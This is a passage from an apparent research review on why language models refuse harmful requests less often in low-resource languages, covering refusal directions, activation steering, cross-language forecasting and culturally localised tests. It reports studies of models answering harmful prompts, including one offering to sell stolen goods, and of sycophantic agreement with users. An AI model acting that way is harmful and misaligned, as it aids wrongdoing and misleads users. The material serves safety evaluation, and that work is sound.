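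The 64 target-language examples mattered most for Llama. With high-resource examples alone, the repair lowered its difference from 26.6 to 19.0 points, but adding the target-language examples raised it to 41.5. They added only about four points for Qwen and Gemma. For Gemma, examples from one low-resource language worked almost as well in another. The classifier's accuracy (F1 score) averaged 0.912 in the same language and 0.908 in a different one. For Llama, it fell from 0.804 to 0.628.

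The remaining failures had different causes in each model. In Gemma, the classifier had mislabelled 94% of the harmful prompts that the model still failed to refuse. In Qwen, the classifier had correctly labelled 68% of such prompts, but the model answered them despite the push. Llama's failures were split about evenly between these two causes. The clearest case is Qwen in Amharic, where the classifier flagged 83.6% of the harmful prompts, but the model still answered more than half of all harmful prompts after a push. A better threshold would help Gemma but make little difference for Qwen.

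A classifier can also detect information in a model's activity that the model does not use. The classifier learned from labelled examples in the target language, which the model did not have. The classifier's success in Amharic shows that the information is present, but not that the model's later layers can use it.

### Whether the score reflects harm or alarming words

The harmless prompts in this study come from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions, while the harmful ones are mostly blunt, so a model could separate the two by reacting to a few alarming words. A harder test uses harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, such as a question about how to kill garden weeds. *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* (2026) reports that with such prompts, the representation of harm is worse in languages with fewer resources. This challenges the idea that models still recognise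 harm in these languages and only fail to act on it.

A model may also react to a word for "bomb" without being able to work out what the user wants. In *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, researchers asked models to summarise in English the harmful goal of a request. Four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters recovered 99.2% of the goals from English requests, but only 10.0% to 48.4% from requests in four lower-resource languages. The other models in the study recovered 60.1% to 94.7%. Aziz and colleagues' models are all in the smaller size range, so a high AUC in Khmer or Amharic may partly reflect a rough sense of the topic.

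Another test by Aziz and colleagues makes it less likely that word-spotting is the full explanation. They tried the repair on IndoSafety, a set of prompts in Indonesian, Javanese, Sundanese and Minangkabau that native speakers wrote or edited. Some of the prompts concern local matters such as regional separatism and religious tensions. The classifier missed only about 5% of the harmful prompts overall, and 2% to 3% of those about local matters. The repair raised refusals from 6% to 68% for Qwen, from 15% to 89% for Gemma and from 16% to 60% for Llama.

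Acting on the label was harder. After a push, Llama still answered 50% of the prompts about local matters, compared with 38% of all the harmful prompts. Qwen answered 39% and 28%, respectively. The harmless prompts were again ordinary Alpaca instructions, so this test does not show whether the classifier can distinguish a harmful question about separatism from a harmless one.

### One refusal signal or several

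Aziz and colleagues could apply a direction from high-resource languages to other languages because earlier work had found that refusal directions are similar across languages. In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) computed a separate direction for each of 14 languages with much the same formula. The cosine similarity between these directions (1 if they are the same, 0 if they are perpendicular) was consistently high. Strengthening the English signal also increased refusal in other languages, and in most of those languages Gemma then refused every harmful prompt.

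Yoruba was the exception. Llama failed to refuse 82.9% of harmful prompts in Yoruba, Qwen 74.0% and Gemma 56.6%, while no other language exceeded 30% in any of the three models. Strengthening the English signal reduced Gemma's failure rate in Yoruba only to 28%.

Wang and colleagues attribute the remaining gaps to weaker separation between harmful and harmless prompts outside English. They measured separation with the silhouette score, which compares each prompt's distance from prompts of its own kind with its distance from the other kind. The score is close to 1 for two tight, distant groups and close to 0 for overlapping ones. For Llama, it was 0.50 in English, 0.22 in German and 0.32 in Yoruba. By this measure, Llama separates the prompts better in Yoruba than in German, yet it refused all but 3.5% of the harmful German prompts. The silhouette score therefore cannot explain Llama's failure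 in Yoruba, though Wang and colleagues suggest that the harmful Yoruba prompts form a compact group that inflates the score.

Yoruba was the only clearly low-resource language in that study, so the exception may have been peculiar to Yoruba. Ivanova tested Qwen2.5-14B and added Belarusian, Tajik and Bashkir, a Turkic language with about 1.1 million native speakers. The silhouette scores in the table measure how well harmful prompts separate from harmless ones.

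| Language | Harmful prompts not refused | Silhouette score | Not refused after strengthening the English signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4.9% | 0.356 | not given |
| Belarusian | 24.7% | 0.169 | 1% |
| Yoruba | 61.5% | 0.085 | not given |
| Bashkir | 87.9% | 0.046 | 41% |
| Tajik | 92.0% | 0.065 | 43% |

Languages share the direction to different degrees. The Belarusian direction is close to the English one and influences refusal in other languages almost as well. The Bashkir and Tajik directions did not reliably influence refusal in any language, including their own. The English signal still cut failures in Bashkir and Tajik by about half, so the mechanism for refusing exists in those languages too.

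Ivanova also found that the Bashkir direction is almost perpendicular to the English one at the layer used for the comparison, but resembles it more at later layers. For Tajik, the best match comes earlier. A study of only one layer could therefore report that the signal is missing when it is present at another layer.

Part of the weakness in Bashkir and Tajik may come from the method. Before computing a direction, Ivanova followed Wang and colleagues in discarding harmful prompts that the model showed no tendency to refuse. In a language where the model refuses about one prompt in ten, that leaves few examples, and the direction may be mostly noise. Translation is another concern, especially for Bashkir, which Ivanova could check only through knowledge of Russian and Turkish.

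Tajik is a useful case because it is close to Persian. In Aziz and colleagues' test, Qwen2.5-7B refused 67.0% of the harmful prompts in Persian, while in a separate study the larger Qwen2.5-14B refused only 8% in Tajik. The studies used different judges, but that is unlikely to explain so large a gap. Tajik's Cyrillic script and the small amount of Tajik text are more plausible causes than its grammar.

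Kompella and Mahajan illustrate how a harm signal shared across languages can still produce uneven refusals. In Sarvam-30B, the harm directions for five Indian languages had a cosine similarity of about 0.90 with the English one, but they were shorter (22 to 25, against 37.4 for English). Harmful and harmless prompts therefore differed in nearly the same way in the Indian languages as in English, but were closer together.

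Sarvam-30B is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many specialised parts, called experts. In the middle of the network, five to seven of the ten experts most closely linked to harm were the same in English and in each Indian language, but at the last layer at most two were. The harm signal is therefore shared at first, but the steps that turn it into a refusal differ by language.

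When Kompella and Mahajan boosted the harm signal once, the boost faded within about two layers and never reached the output. When they repeated it at every step of the reply, the model refused 65% of the harmful prompts it had previously answered, and only 4% of the harmless ones. The samples were small, but the results support the view that the model represents the harm without acting on it. *Minionese* similarly concludes that harmful content in low-resource languages produces very little activity along the refusal directions, which leaves the refusal mechanism "intact but untriggered".

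### A near-zero signal in four African languages

In *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026) found almost no shared signal. They built their dataset, LoDNA, from Do-Not-Answer, an English collection of questions that an assistant should decline. Native speakers of Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili corrected machine translations of the questions and then wrote localised versions.

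The researchers computed the difference between the average activity for harmful and harmless prompts, r, in English and in each target language. They then calculated what share of the English signal the target language retains:

retained share = (r_English · r_target) / (r_English · r_English)

A share of 100% means the target language moves activity as far along the English direction as English does. Across three models (Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B) and four languages, the share for translated prompts was below 10% in 11 of the 12 pairings. The exception was Swahili in Llama, at 27%. In six pairings the share was negative, so harmful prompts looked slightly less harmful than harmless ones.

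The retained share equals the cosine similarity multiplied by the ratio of the target signal's length to the English signal's length. For Swahili in Llama, the share is 0.46 × 0.59 = 0.27. Hausa in Llama has almost the same length ratio (0.57), but its cosine similarity is −0.03, so its retained share is close to zero. Over all 12 pairings, the target signal is 28% to 60% as long as the English one, so the low retained shares come mainly from the target signal's direction. By the same calculation, the Indian languages in Sarvam-30B retain roughly 53% to 60%.

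Native speakers who read the replies found problems beyond refusal. Qwen answered a Twi prompt in French because it mistook the language for Wolof, and Mistral produced strings that are not Amharic words. AfriqueQwen, a model with extra training on African languages, answered another Twi prompt with a Bible reference, which is consistent with scripture making up a large share of the web text in many smaller languages. But Mistral also gave a fairly coherent Swahili reply that offered to find a buyer for stolen goods, so poor comprehension does not explain every failure.

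### Where the studies conflict

The studies mostly measure different properties of the same internal activity.

| Study | Models | Languages besides English | Property | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aziz and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B | 22, of which 6 low-resource | Separation along a shared direction (AUC) | Mostly above 0.85 |
| Wang and colleagues | The same three and others | 13 | Direction; separation in all dimensions | Similar directions, weaker separation |
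| Ivanova | Qwen2.5-14B | Belarusian, Bashkir, Tajik, Yoruba | Direction; separation in all dimensions | Both close to English only in Belarusian, or less so |
| Kompella and Mahajan | Sarvam-30B | 5 Indian languages | Direction; size of the signal | Cosine about 0.90; 59% to 67% as large |
| Oppong and colleagues | Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B | Twi, Hausa, Amharic, Swahili | Direction and size combined | Below 10% in 11 of 12 pairings |

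The same data can give a low silhouette score and a high AUC. The silhouette score uses distances in all dimensions, including ones that vary with topic, length or style, while the AUC uses only the position along one direction. Suppose the model's activity has ten equally noisy dimensions, and harmful and harmless prompts differ on average in only one of them, by three standard deviations. The silhouette score is then only about 0.17, as in Belarusian, but the AUC along that dimension is 0.98. If the difference is about 1.5 standard deviations, the silhouette score is about 0.05, as in Bashkir, and the AUC is still 0.85. Ivanova's low scores therefore do not prove that the model cannot recognise harm in these languages.

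However, the findings of Aziz and colleagues and Oppong and colleagues do conflict. Both studies tested Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B in Amharic and Swahili. Oppong and colleagues found a negative retained share for Qwen in both languages, which means that harmful prompts scored lower on average than harmless ones. That would normally put the AUC below 0.5, but Aziz and colleagues found values far above 0.5. The choice of layer might matter for Llama (layer 10 in one study, 16 in the other), but the studies used adjacent layers for Qwen.

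The most likely explanation is that the studies chose their prompts differently. Aziz and colleagues used translations of the same harmless prompts in every language. Oppong and colleagues took theirs from different datasets: an English safety dataset, a collection of parallel English and Twi sentences, and general instruction data for the other languages. Their difference between harmful and harmless averages therefore includes any difference in genre, which varies by language. The results for two languages could easily point in unrelated directions even if the model represents harm the same way in both.

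The harmful prompts also differ. LoDNA includes questions about whether the assistant can prescribe antidepressants or whether a business can sue a competitor for defamation, which have little in common with a blunt request for help with a crime. A signal that responds to obvious crime may not respond to these questions. The matched prompts of Aziz and colleagues therefore give better evidence on whether languages share a signal for bluntly harmful requests, but little evidence about subtler ones.

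Oppong and colleagues also report that translated and localised prompts produce nearly the same direction, with cosine similarities of 0.95 to 0.996. But both calculations subtract the same average for harmless prompts, which raises the similarity whatever the translated and localised prompts contain, so the result is weak evidence that localisation makes no difference.

Even the refusal rates depend on how the replies are labelled. Wang and colleagues translated replies into English and used a classifier called WildGuard, while Aziz and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini the original replies. Wang and colleagues report that Gemma failed to refuse 56.6% of harmful prompts in Yoruba, while Aziz and colleagues' figures imply 33.4%. For Llama in Korean, Wang and colleagues' figure is the lower one (29.2% against 49.5%). Replacing GPT-4o-mini with a third judge, PolyGuard, raises Llama's refusal rate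 in Korean from 50.5% to 95.6%. A 20-point gap between two studies may therefore not reflect any difference in the models' behaviour.

### Shared safety pathways

Other researchers look for the parts of a network that produce refusals and measure how many of them two languages share. In *Who Transfers Safety?*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) identified individual units, called neurons, that matter for refusals but not for ordinary replies. Models were safer in languages that shared more of these neurons with English.

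In *Who Bridges Safety?*, Miao, Qiu and colleagues (2026) extended this from single neurons to connections between them. They linked two neurons in neighbouring layers if they tended to be active together on harmful prompts, or if changing one clearly changed the other. The resulting chains are safety pathways, and the part a language has in common with English is its shared pathway. In Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, languages with larger shared pathways again had lower unsafe response rates.

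This correlation covers only nine languages besides English, and it does not show which step fails. The researchers found the pathways by tracing what contributes to a refusal, so a small overlap could mean that the model recognises less harm in a language, or that it recognises the harm but responds differently. Tracing may also detect more pathways in a language simply because the model refuses more in it.

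In a stronger test, Miao and colleagues trained three models on harmful requests and refusals in English and other languages, but updated only the parameters on the English safety pathways, less than 1% of the total. As a control, they updated the same number of parameters on randomly chosen pathways. The table shows unsafe response rates on MultiJail, averaged over languages.

| Model | Before training | Random pathways | Safety pathways |
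|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 10.9% | 9.6% | 2.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 28.1% | 26.9% | 8.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 31.9% | 9.0% | 5.0% |

In Gemma and Qwen, the choice of pathways accounted for nearly all of the improvement. In Llama, changing random pathways produced most of the improvement, so the training examples probably mattered more there than which pathways were changed.

The researchers then left one language at a time out of Gemma's training. The average unsafe response rate in the omitted languages still fell from 10.1% to 3.9%. The rate fell from 10.2% to 1.9% in Korean, but only from 13.0% to 7.3% in Bengali. Training in some languages can strengthen refusals in others, as one would expect if the languages share part of the same mechanism. However, the benefit is uneven even among five languages.

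## Predicting the gap for an untested language

A developer with no test results for a language can still predict the safety gap from earlier tests of how the same model and others handled the same requests in other languages. The developer can also consider how much text the language has online, which script it uses, how much its grammar differs from that of English, and how similarly a model represents the language and English internally. So far, researchers have mostly predicted safety from earlier test results and used language features to predict ability, such as skill at mathematics.

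### Forecasting from earlier safety tests

Zhang and colleagues' item response model, which splits a refusal gap by prompt and language, can also make forecasts. It gives the probability of a safe reply as σ(α × [(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)]), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x). The table applies this formula to one prompt, using invented values of realistic size.

| Term | Meaning | English | Target language |
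|---|---|---|---|
| θ | The model's general safety | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| δ | Change in the model's safety in this language | 0 | −0.3 |
| β | Hardness of the prompt in English | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| γ | Difficulty the language adds to every prompt | 0 | 0.3 |
| τ | Extra difficulty of this prompt in this language | 0 | 0.5 |
| α | How sharply the prompt separates safer from less safe models | 2 | 2 |
| | Probability of a safe reply | 95% | 69% |

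In English, δ, γ and τ are zero by definition, so the probability is σ(2 × (1.3 + 0.2)) = σ(3.0) ≈ 0.95. In the target language, it is σ(2 × [(1.3 − 0.3) − (−0.2 + 0.3 + 0.5)]) = σ(0.8) ≈ 0.69. Without the prompt-specific term τ, it would be 0.86.

To estimate the terms, Zhang and colleagues sent each of MultiJail's 315 prompts to each of the 61 configurations ten times in every language. GPT-5.2 graded the replies. The repetition matters because a model may refuse a prompt in one run and answer it in the next, which happened more often in low-resource languages.

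English was the least safe language for 22 configurations: 16 from Grok, all four from DeepSeek and two of the five from Claude. Across the Grok configurations, 22.0% of replies in English were unsafe, compared with 15.4% in Javanese, 14.7% in Swahili and 12.3% in Bengali. Removing replies in which Grok had evidently not understood the language changed these rates by less than one percentage point. On a second dataset, XSafety, 22 of 53 configurations were least safe in English. Eight of these were GPT configurations, although GPT models in the main test were often least safe in Swahili or Javanese. A forecaster therefore needs to know the model family to predict even the direction of the gap.

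The prompt-specific term τ is the hardest to forecast. A regression on language and type of harm explained only 8.2% of its variation, so knowing both barely helps predict whether a given prompt will be unusually hard to refuse. Translation quality explains even less of the variation overall, but a single bad translation can greatly change the result for its prompt. In the Bengali version of MultiJail, a request to hot-wire a car became a request to warm one up, and models answered it far more often than the English original. Native speakers found noticeable problems in 11% of the Chinese, Thai and Bengali translations, so some of the apparent gap in a translated test comes from translation errors.

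### What happens when a language is hidden

Zhang and colleagues tested the forecasts by hiding some of the results, fitting the model to the rest and predicting the hidden ones. They hid a random fifth, then one whole language at a time, then one whole model family at a time. The AUC here is the chance that a randomly chosen safe reply had a higher predicted probability of being safe than a randomly chosen unsafe one.

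| Predictor | Random fifth hidden | One language hidden | One model family hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's average safety | 0.701 | 0.701 | 0.500 |
| Average for the same prompt in the same language | 0.894 | 0.500 | 0.863 |
| Item response model without τ | 0.887 | 0.875 | 0.807 |
| Full item response model | 0.939 | 0.875 | 0.834 |

The paper's headline AUC of 0.940 comes from the random split (pooling the five rounds instead of averaging them adds 0.001). It measures how well the model predicts missing results for languages already in its training data. For an untested language, the relevant figure is 0.875, with a range of 0.765 to 0.910 across languages.

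When a language is hidden, there are no replies from which to estimate τ, γ or δ, so these terms add nothing to the forecast. The forecast then depends only on how safe each model is and how hard each prompt is, both estimated from the other nine languages. This in effect assumes that the new language will behave like the others.

The 0.875 is less impressive than it looks, partly because of the simple predictors it was compared with. The prompt-and-language average needs data from the hidden language, so it could do no better than chance, and it scored 0.500. A fairer comparison would be each prompt's average safety in the other nine languages, perhaps combined with the model's own average. Zhang and colleagues did not include it, so it is unclear how much of the 0.875 requires an item response model.

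The other is that AUC measures how well a forecaster ranks cases, not how close the predicted rates are to the true ones. If a forecaster predicts safe replies 95%, 90% and 85% of the time for three prompts and the true rates are 70%, 60% and 50%, the ranking is perfect but the predictions are 25 to 35 percentage points too high. In the worked example, a forecaster who knows nothing about the target language would leave δ, γ and τ, which make up most of the refusal gap, at zero and predict 95% instead of 69%. The test therefore shows that a developer can guess which prompts and models are most likely to fail in a new language, but not that a developer can guess how often they will fail.

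The last column is useful to a developer with a new model. When the whole model family was hidden, simply averaging other models' results on the same prompt in the same language predicted better (0.863) than the item response model (0.834). If someone has already tested other companies' models in Swahili, those results are a good guide to which Swahili prompts will cause problems for the new model.

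Results from a neighbouring language are a weaker guide to particular prompts. *IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) tested models in 12 South Asian languages and found that the safety judgement on the same prompt agreed across languages in only 12.8% of cases. Judgements may be more consistent than this suggests. If agreement means that all 12 languages match, 12.8% would arise even if models independently gave the usual judgement 84% of the time in each language. Two languages could then have similar overall refusal rates even though models fail on different requests in each.

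### Forecasting ability from features of a language

The features of an untested language might show what is unusual about it, which test records cannot do. Research on this is further along for ability than for safety. In *DEPART*, Uppadhyay, Kodali and colleagues (2026) asked how much of the difference in ability between languages they could predict before running a benchmark. They tested seven open models, with 3.5 to 122 billion parameters, on 15 benchmarks covering 63 languages. Nine of the benchmarks test knowledge and understanding, and six test reasoning.

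Their starting model treats each score as a sum:

score = overall average + benchmark effect + language effect + model effect + noise

The language effects had a standard deviation of 7.8 percentage points for understanding and 8.8 for reasoning. The researchers then added features of each language: its resource class, its distance from English in grammar, sound system and geography, its script and its language family. This reduced the unexplained standard deviation to 3.5 points for understanding and 2.1 for reasoning. Variance is the square of the standard deviation, so the features explain roughly 1 − (3.5 / 7.8)², or 80%, of the variance for understanding. The published figures, which average over the uncertainty in the estimates, are 79% for understanding and 92% for reasoning.

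These shares have wide margins (57% to 93% for understanding, 73% to 99% for reasoning), and the features were fitted to the same languages whose differences they are meant to explain. Script and family also split the 63 languages into many small groups, some with a single member. This problem was extreme in Uppadhyay and colleagues' third set of benchmarks, on translation and summarising, which covered only 12 languages. Nine of the ten scripts in that set were each used by only one language, so the model could not separate the effect of a script from that of its language. The researchers therefore left those results out of the main analysis.

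The strongest single predictor is how closely a model's representation of a language resembles its representation of English. It depends on both the model and the language, and it isn't included in the 79% and 92%. Uppadhyay and colleagues recorded each model's middle-layer activity on professionally translated sentences from FLORES-200, a collection in 200 languages. They measured how closely the pattern of similarities among the sentences in one language matched the pattern in English. An increase of one standard deviation in this measure went with scores 6.5 points higher in understanding and 9.4 points higher in reasoning. A developer can calculate it for any language in FLORES-200 without a benchmark, which makes it an easy early warning. But it is a correlation, so making a language's representation more like that of English might not raise its scores.

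DEPART also includes a held-out test, in which predictions missed the true score by about 4 points for understanding and 7 for reasoning. But the researchers hid a language's results on one benchmark at a time and kept its other results in the training data, so the test measures how well one can predict a new benchmark score for a language that already has results. The error would probably be larger for a language with none. The measured error also grew as language resources shrank. For reasoning, it was 5.0 points in class 4 and 10.6 in class 1, though the class 1 figure rests on only five held-out cases. Class 0, which contains most of the world's languages, was not in the study.

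### A harder test with mathematics

The best evidence on unseen languages comes from *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (Enevoldsen, Herchert and colleagues, 2026). The paper uses school mathematics because the right answer is the same in every language. Native speakers translated and checked 100 word-problem templates in 15 languages, adapting names, currencies and units. Each template has 20 versions with different details in each language, for a total of 30,000 questions. The analysis covers 46 setups of open models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and a model tested with step-by-step reasoning on and off counts as two setups.

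The amount of web text in a language mattered more than its distance from English. For a model with about 7 billion parameters, a language with seven times as many web pages had roughly 2.2 times the odds of a correct answer. With about 25 billion parameters, the factor fell to 1.7. A larger model therefore narrows the gap due to scarce text, and so does step-by-step reasoning. Greater grammatical distance from English lowered the odds by about a fifth at both model sizes, with no sign that a larger model reduces this effect.

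Part of the narrowing is a ceiling effect. Large models already answer nearly everything correctly in English, so they can improve only in other languages. When Enevoldsen and colleagues kept only models that scored below 90% in English, the narrowing shrank by about 30% but did not disappear. The distance result is harder to interpret because tokenizers also tend to split words into more tokens in the languages that differ most from English in grammar, and 15 languages are too few to fully separate the two effects.

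To test prediction, the researchers hid one language, refitted their statistical model to the other 14 and forecast every AI model's score in the hidden one. The average error was 5.98 percentage points. Assuming that each AI model would match its average in the other languages gave an error of almost 10 points. A language's average difficulty across all AI models was easier to predict, with an error of about 3 points.

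The researchers also gave the forecast a small sample from the hidden language.

| Templates from the hidden language | Average error for one model (points) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5.98 |
| 1 | 8.38 |
| 2 | 7.02 |
| 5 | 5.63 |
| 10 | 4.19 |
| 20 | 2.73 |

Using only one or two templates made the forecast worse, probably because the 20 versions of a template share its peculiarities, and a template that is easy in one language can be hard in another. The fitted model has no term for this variation, so it gives the 20 near-copies far too much weight. A developer who tests many rewordings of a few harmful requests could make the same mistake.

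Language features accounted for 92% of the variation between languages but only 23% of the variation specific to a model in a language. This makes them less useful to a developer, who usually wants to know about one model. In an extreme case, Apertus-70B's size and the features of English predicted a score of 75%, but it scored 23% in English and much better in other languages. Several large models also scored well below their predictions in Estonian. Genetic distance similarly predicts a group's average accuracy far better than one person's error.

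### English as the starting point

Most of these forecasts measure distance from English, assuming that models do best in English. Moskvina, Montero and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Large Language Models do not comprehend all natural languages*, questioned that assumption. They asked GPT-4o, Grok-3 and DeepSeek-V3 simple questions about short scenarios, such as who had deceived whom, in 12 languages. English was not the best language for any of the three. GPT-4o was right 94% of the time in Spanish and 82% in English, and DeepSeek-V3 reached 93% in Italian and 75% in English. In all three models, distance from Spanish predicted accuracy better than distance from English did.

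Spanish had an advantage in this comparison because the researchers chose it as a reference after seeing that models did well in it. The statistical evidence is also weaker than the tiny reported margins suggest, because the analysis treats thousands of answers as separate observations, but distance from Spanish takes only 12 values, one for each language. Still, the finding fits the Grok results above. English can be the wrong baseline for both comprehension and safety, even though it has the most data.

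### Whether predictors of ability also predict safety

If the features that predict mathematics scores also predicted refusal, a developer could use these methods directly. The closest test concerns sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's opinion whether or not it is right. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (Shah, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested six open models in 38 languages, with prompts on 33 topics from diet to illegal activities. The researchers supplied the replies instead of having the models write them. For each prompt, they compared one reply that agreed with the user and one that disagreed or refused, and checked which the model rated as more probable per token.

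Sycophancy was higher in languages with fewer resources. Mistral-7B preferred the agreeing reply 28.0% of the time in high-resource languages, 52.8% in low-resource ones and 57.2% in five languages that are almost absent from instruction data (Assamese, Burmese, Khmer, Lao and Odia). Sarvam-M, a model built for Indian languages, had rates of 20.5%, 19.5% and 56.8% in the same three groups. Its low rate in the middle group, which is mostly South Asian languages, shows that targeted training can keep sycophancy from rising in low-resource languages.

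These rates may partly measure comprehension. A model that understood nothing would pick the agreeing reply about half the time, unless one reply was more probable for other reasons. A rise from 28% to 57% could therefore reflect poorer comprehension rather than greater sycophancy. The gap was also about as large for harmless topics as for dangerous ones, as one would expect from a general loss of comprehension.

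Shah and colleagues then ran a regression for each model, first with resource tier alone and then with script and language family added. R² rose by 0.18 to 0.31 for every model, and they concluded that the structure of a language influences sycophancy beyond the effect of its resources. The sample is too small to support this. The paper's list of languages has ten families and 18 scripts, and 13 of the scripts are each used by only one language on the list. The regression has a separate parameter for each of those 13 languages, so it fits their sycophancy rates exactly, whatever they are.

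The regression has 26 independent parameters for 38 data points, counting tier, family and script categories as the paper lists them. With that many parameters, even meaningless categories would produce an R² of about 0.68 on average. Adjusted R² corrects for the number of parameters and can fall below zero when the categories explain less than meaningless ones would on average. The adjusted values below are calculated from the published R² values and this parameter count.

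| Model | R², tier only | R², with script and family | Adjusted R², tier only | Adjusted R², with script and family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.32 | 0.61 | 0.29 | −0.20 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.59 | 0.34 |
| Aya-Expanse-8B | 0.33 | 0.65 | 0.29 | −0.09 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.48 | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.21 |
| Sarvam-M | 0.72 | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.71 |

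After the correction, adding script and family makes the fit worse for five of the six models and leaves Sarvam-M about the same. Shah and colleagues did not test the regression on languages left out of the fit, where the extra categories would probably make predictions worse. Resource tier alone does much better, explaining between about 30% and 70% of the variation in sycophancy with only two parameters besides the average.

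The paper also names the number of tokens per word as a driver of sycophancy. The two are correlated in the general-purpose models, but languages with little data also tend to be split into more tokens, so the correlation doesn't show whether the token count or the lack of data matters. Enevoldsen and colleagues partly separated these factors by testing whether a model that splits a language into more tokens than other models do also performs worse in it. They found no clear effect on mathematics.

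Refusal follows ability less closely than sycophancy does. Resource tiers predicted the average refusal rates of the small open models that Aziz and colleagues tested, but Grok and Olmo showed the opposite pattern. Olmo, for example, gave more unsafe answers in Greek than in Amharic, the lower-resource language. In mathematics, larger models have a smaller gap between high- and low-resource languages, but the larger of the two older Apertus models had the larger safety gap.

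One possible reason for the mismatch is that a model needs some command of a language both to recognise a harmful request and to write a harmful answer, so ability affects safety in opposite ways. As ability rises from almost nothing, unsafe answers may at first become more common, because the model can now write them, and become rarer only once the refusals it learned in English carry over. A prediction that assumes safety rises linearly with a language's resources would miss this pattern. No study described here has tested the idea directly, but it would explain why Olmo does worst in languages that it handles moderately well.

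Internal similarity to English might predict refusal better than the amount of text does, since refusal seems to depend on a signal that languages partly share, but DEPART included no safety tests. However, *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) broke the internal activity of three model families into features in eight languages and found no link between the sharing of features across languages and the depth of the safety signal. The relation between safety and language also differed by model architecture. The analysis used only the top five features at a single layer, so it may have missed a weaker link. A developer who finds that a model represents Khmer much like English can expect better comprehension in Khmer, but so far has little basis for expecting more refusals.

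### What a developer could forecast today

A developer could predict an open model's math score in a new language to within about 6 points, provided the language resembles the 15 in the study. A developer who has tested a set of harmful prompts in several languages could also rank those prompts by how likely the model's safety training is to fail on them in the next language.

There is no comparable published error for predictions of the refusal rate itself, but earlier results allow a rough check. Suppose a developer had run Neuwinger and colleagues' short requests in every language except Yoruba, and assumed that the unsafe response rate in Yoruba would equal the average rate across the other non-English languages. This forecast would have been wrong by about 3 percentage points or less for six of the eight models. It would have been about 11 points too low for Llama-3.3-70B and about 14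 points too low for Apertus-v1.5-8B, and these two errors matter more than the six close forecasts.

Forecasts based only on similar languages can still be far off. Aziz and colleagues' six low-resource languages include Amharic, in which Qwen2.5-7B refused 4.4% of harmful prompts, and Yoruba, in which it refused 43.5%. Forecasting each rate from the other five languages would have given 34% for Amharic, which is 29 points too high, and 26% for Yoruba, which is 18 points too low.

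A sharp drop in refusals of harmless requests may be a warning sign. Both models whose Yoruba results the average predicted poorly also refused far fewer harmless requests in Yoruba than in other languages. If a model that is usually overcautious refuses almost no harmless requests in a new language, it probably refuses fewer harmful ones there too. A developer can collect harmless requests much more easily than harmful ones, because translators and models have no reason to decline the work. Two models are too few to establish a rule, and the sign would be useless for a model like Olmo, which rarely refuses harmless requests in any language.

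For many languages, any of these forecasts would extrapolate beyond the data. The mathematics study includes no language from sub-Saharan Africa or South-East Asia. Zhang and colleagues' ten languages include Swahili, Javanese and Bengali, but none with as little text as Twi, Igala or Bashkir. There is also no estimate of the effect of a script missing from the data, or of a familiar language written in an unfamiliar script, such as Hindi in Latin letters.

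Forecasts may also have to extrapolate across models. Zhang and colleagues tested mainly the smaller, cheaper versions of closed models. The mathematics study used open models with up to 72 billion parameters, and the sycophancy study used open models with up to 24 billion. Predicting the gap for a much stronger new model therefore requires extrapolation even in Swahili, one of the best-tested African languages. The most useful data would then be other recent models' results on the same Swahili prompts.

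## Separating the effect of culture from the effect of language

A translated test changes the language of a harmful request but keeps the institutions, people and assumptions of the original. It can show that a model refuses less often in Korean than in English, but not whether the model would recognise a crime specific to Korea. Many Korean tenants, for example, pay their landlord a large lump-sum deposit, known as jeonse, and fraudsters exploit the system. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) point out in *XL-SafetyBench* that nobody would discover a jeonse scam by translating generic English prompts.

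The right answer can also depend on the country. *Pak3H* (Hashmat, Naseem and Raza, 2026) adapts questions for Pakistan, including one that asks at what age children can stay home alone. The original answer cites the American Academy of Pediatrics, so a literal Urdu translation would still give American advice. The adapted answer cites a section of the Pakistan Penal Code about abandoning children under 12.

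Translated prompts may also be worded differently from what users typically write. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) notes that its testers translated English prompts into formal Farsi, although native speakers may write to a chatbot in a very different, informal style.

### Global and local harms

The Aya red-teaming dataset, a collection of harmful prompts that people wrote in eight languages, labels each prompt "global" or "local". People would recognise global harms almost anywhere, such as instructions for making a bomb. Local harms depend on a country's institutions, history or laws.

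The boundary is not sharp, because a local harm such as jeonse fraud is also an instance of a more general one, deceiving people to take their money. Sabadin and colleagues argue that harmful acts, such as demanding payment or isolating someone, carry over between languages better than the words for them. If this untested hypothesis is right, a model could recognise jeonse fraud as fraud without having seen many examples, but might struggle with a request that is harmful only because of a local law or taboo.

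Researchers can localise a test by adding local names to a prompt about a global harm or by writing a prompt about a local harm. The localised prompts in MSafeTemp and LoDNA began as English requests, so they mostly test global harms with local details.

### Four versions of one request

Lee and colleagues separated language from setting in ROK-FORTRESS, the English and Korean test described earlier. Of its 1,235 tasks, 565 mention no particular country and have only an English and a Korean version. The other 670 refer to specific places, agencies or people, and each has four versions:

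| | US setting | Korean setting |
|---|---|---|
| English | The original prompt | The prompt with Korean places, people and institutions |
| Korean | A translation that keeps the US details | A Korean prompt with Korean details |

Native Korean speakers chose replacements with a comparable role and kept the harmful aim. For example, they replaced Groom Lake, a US military test site, with South Korea's Anheung Test Site.

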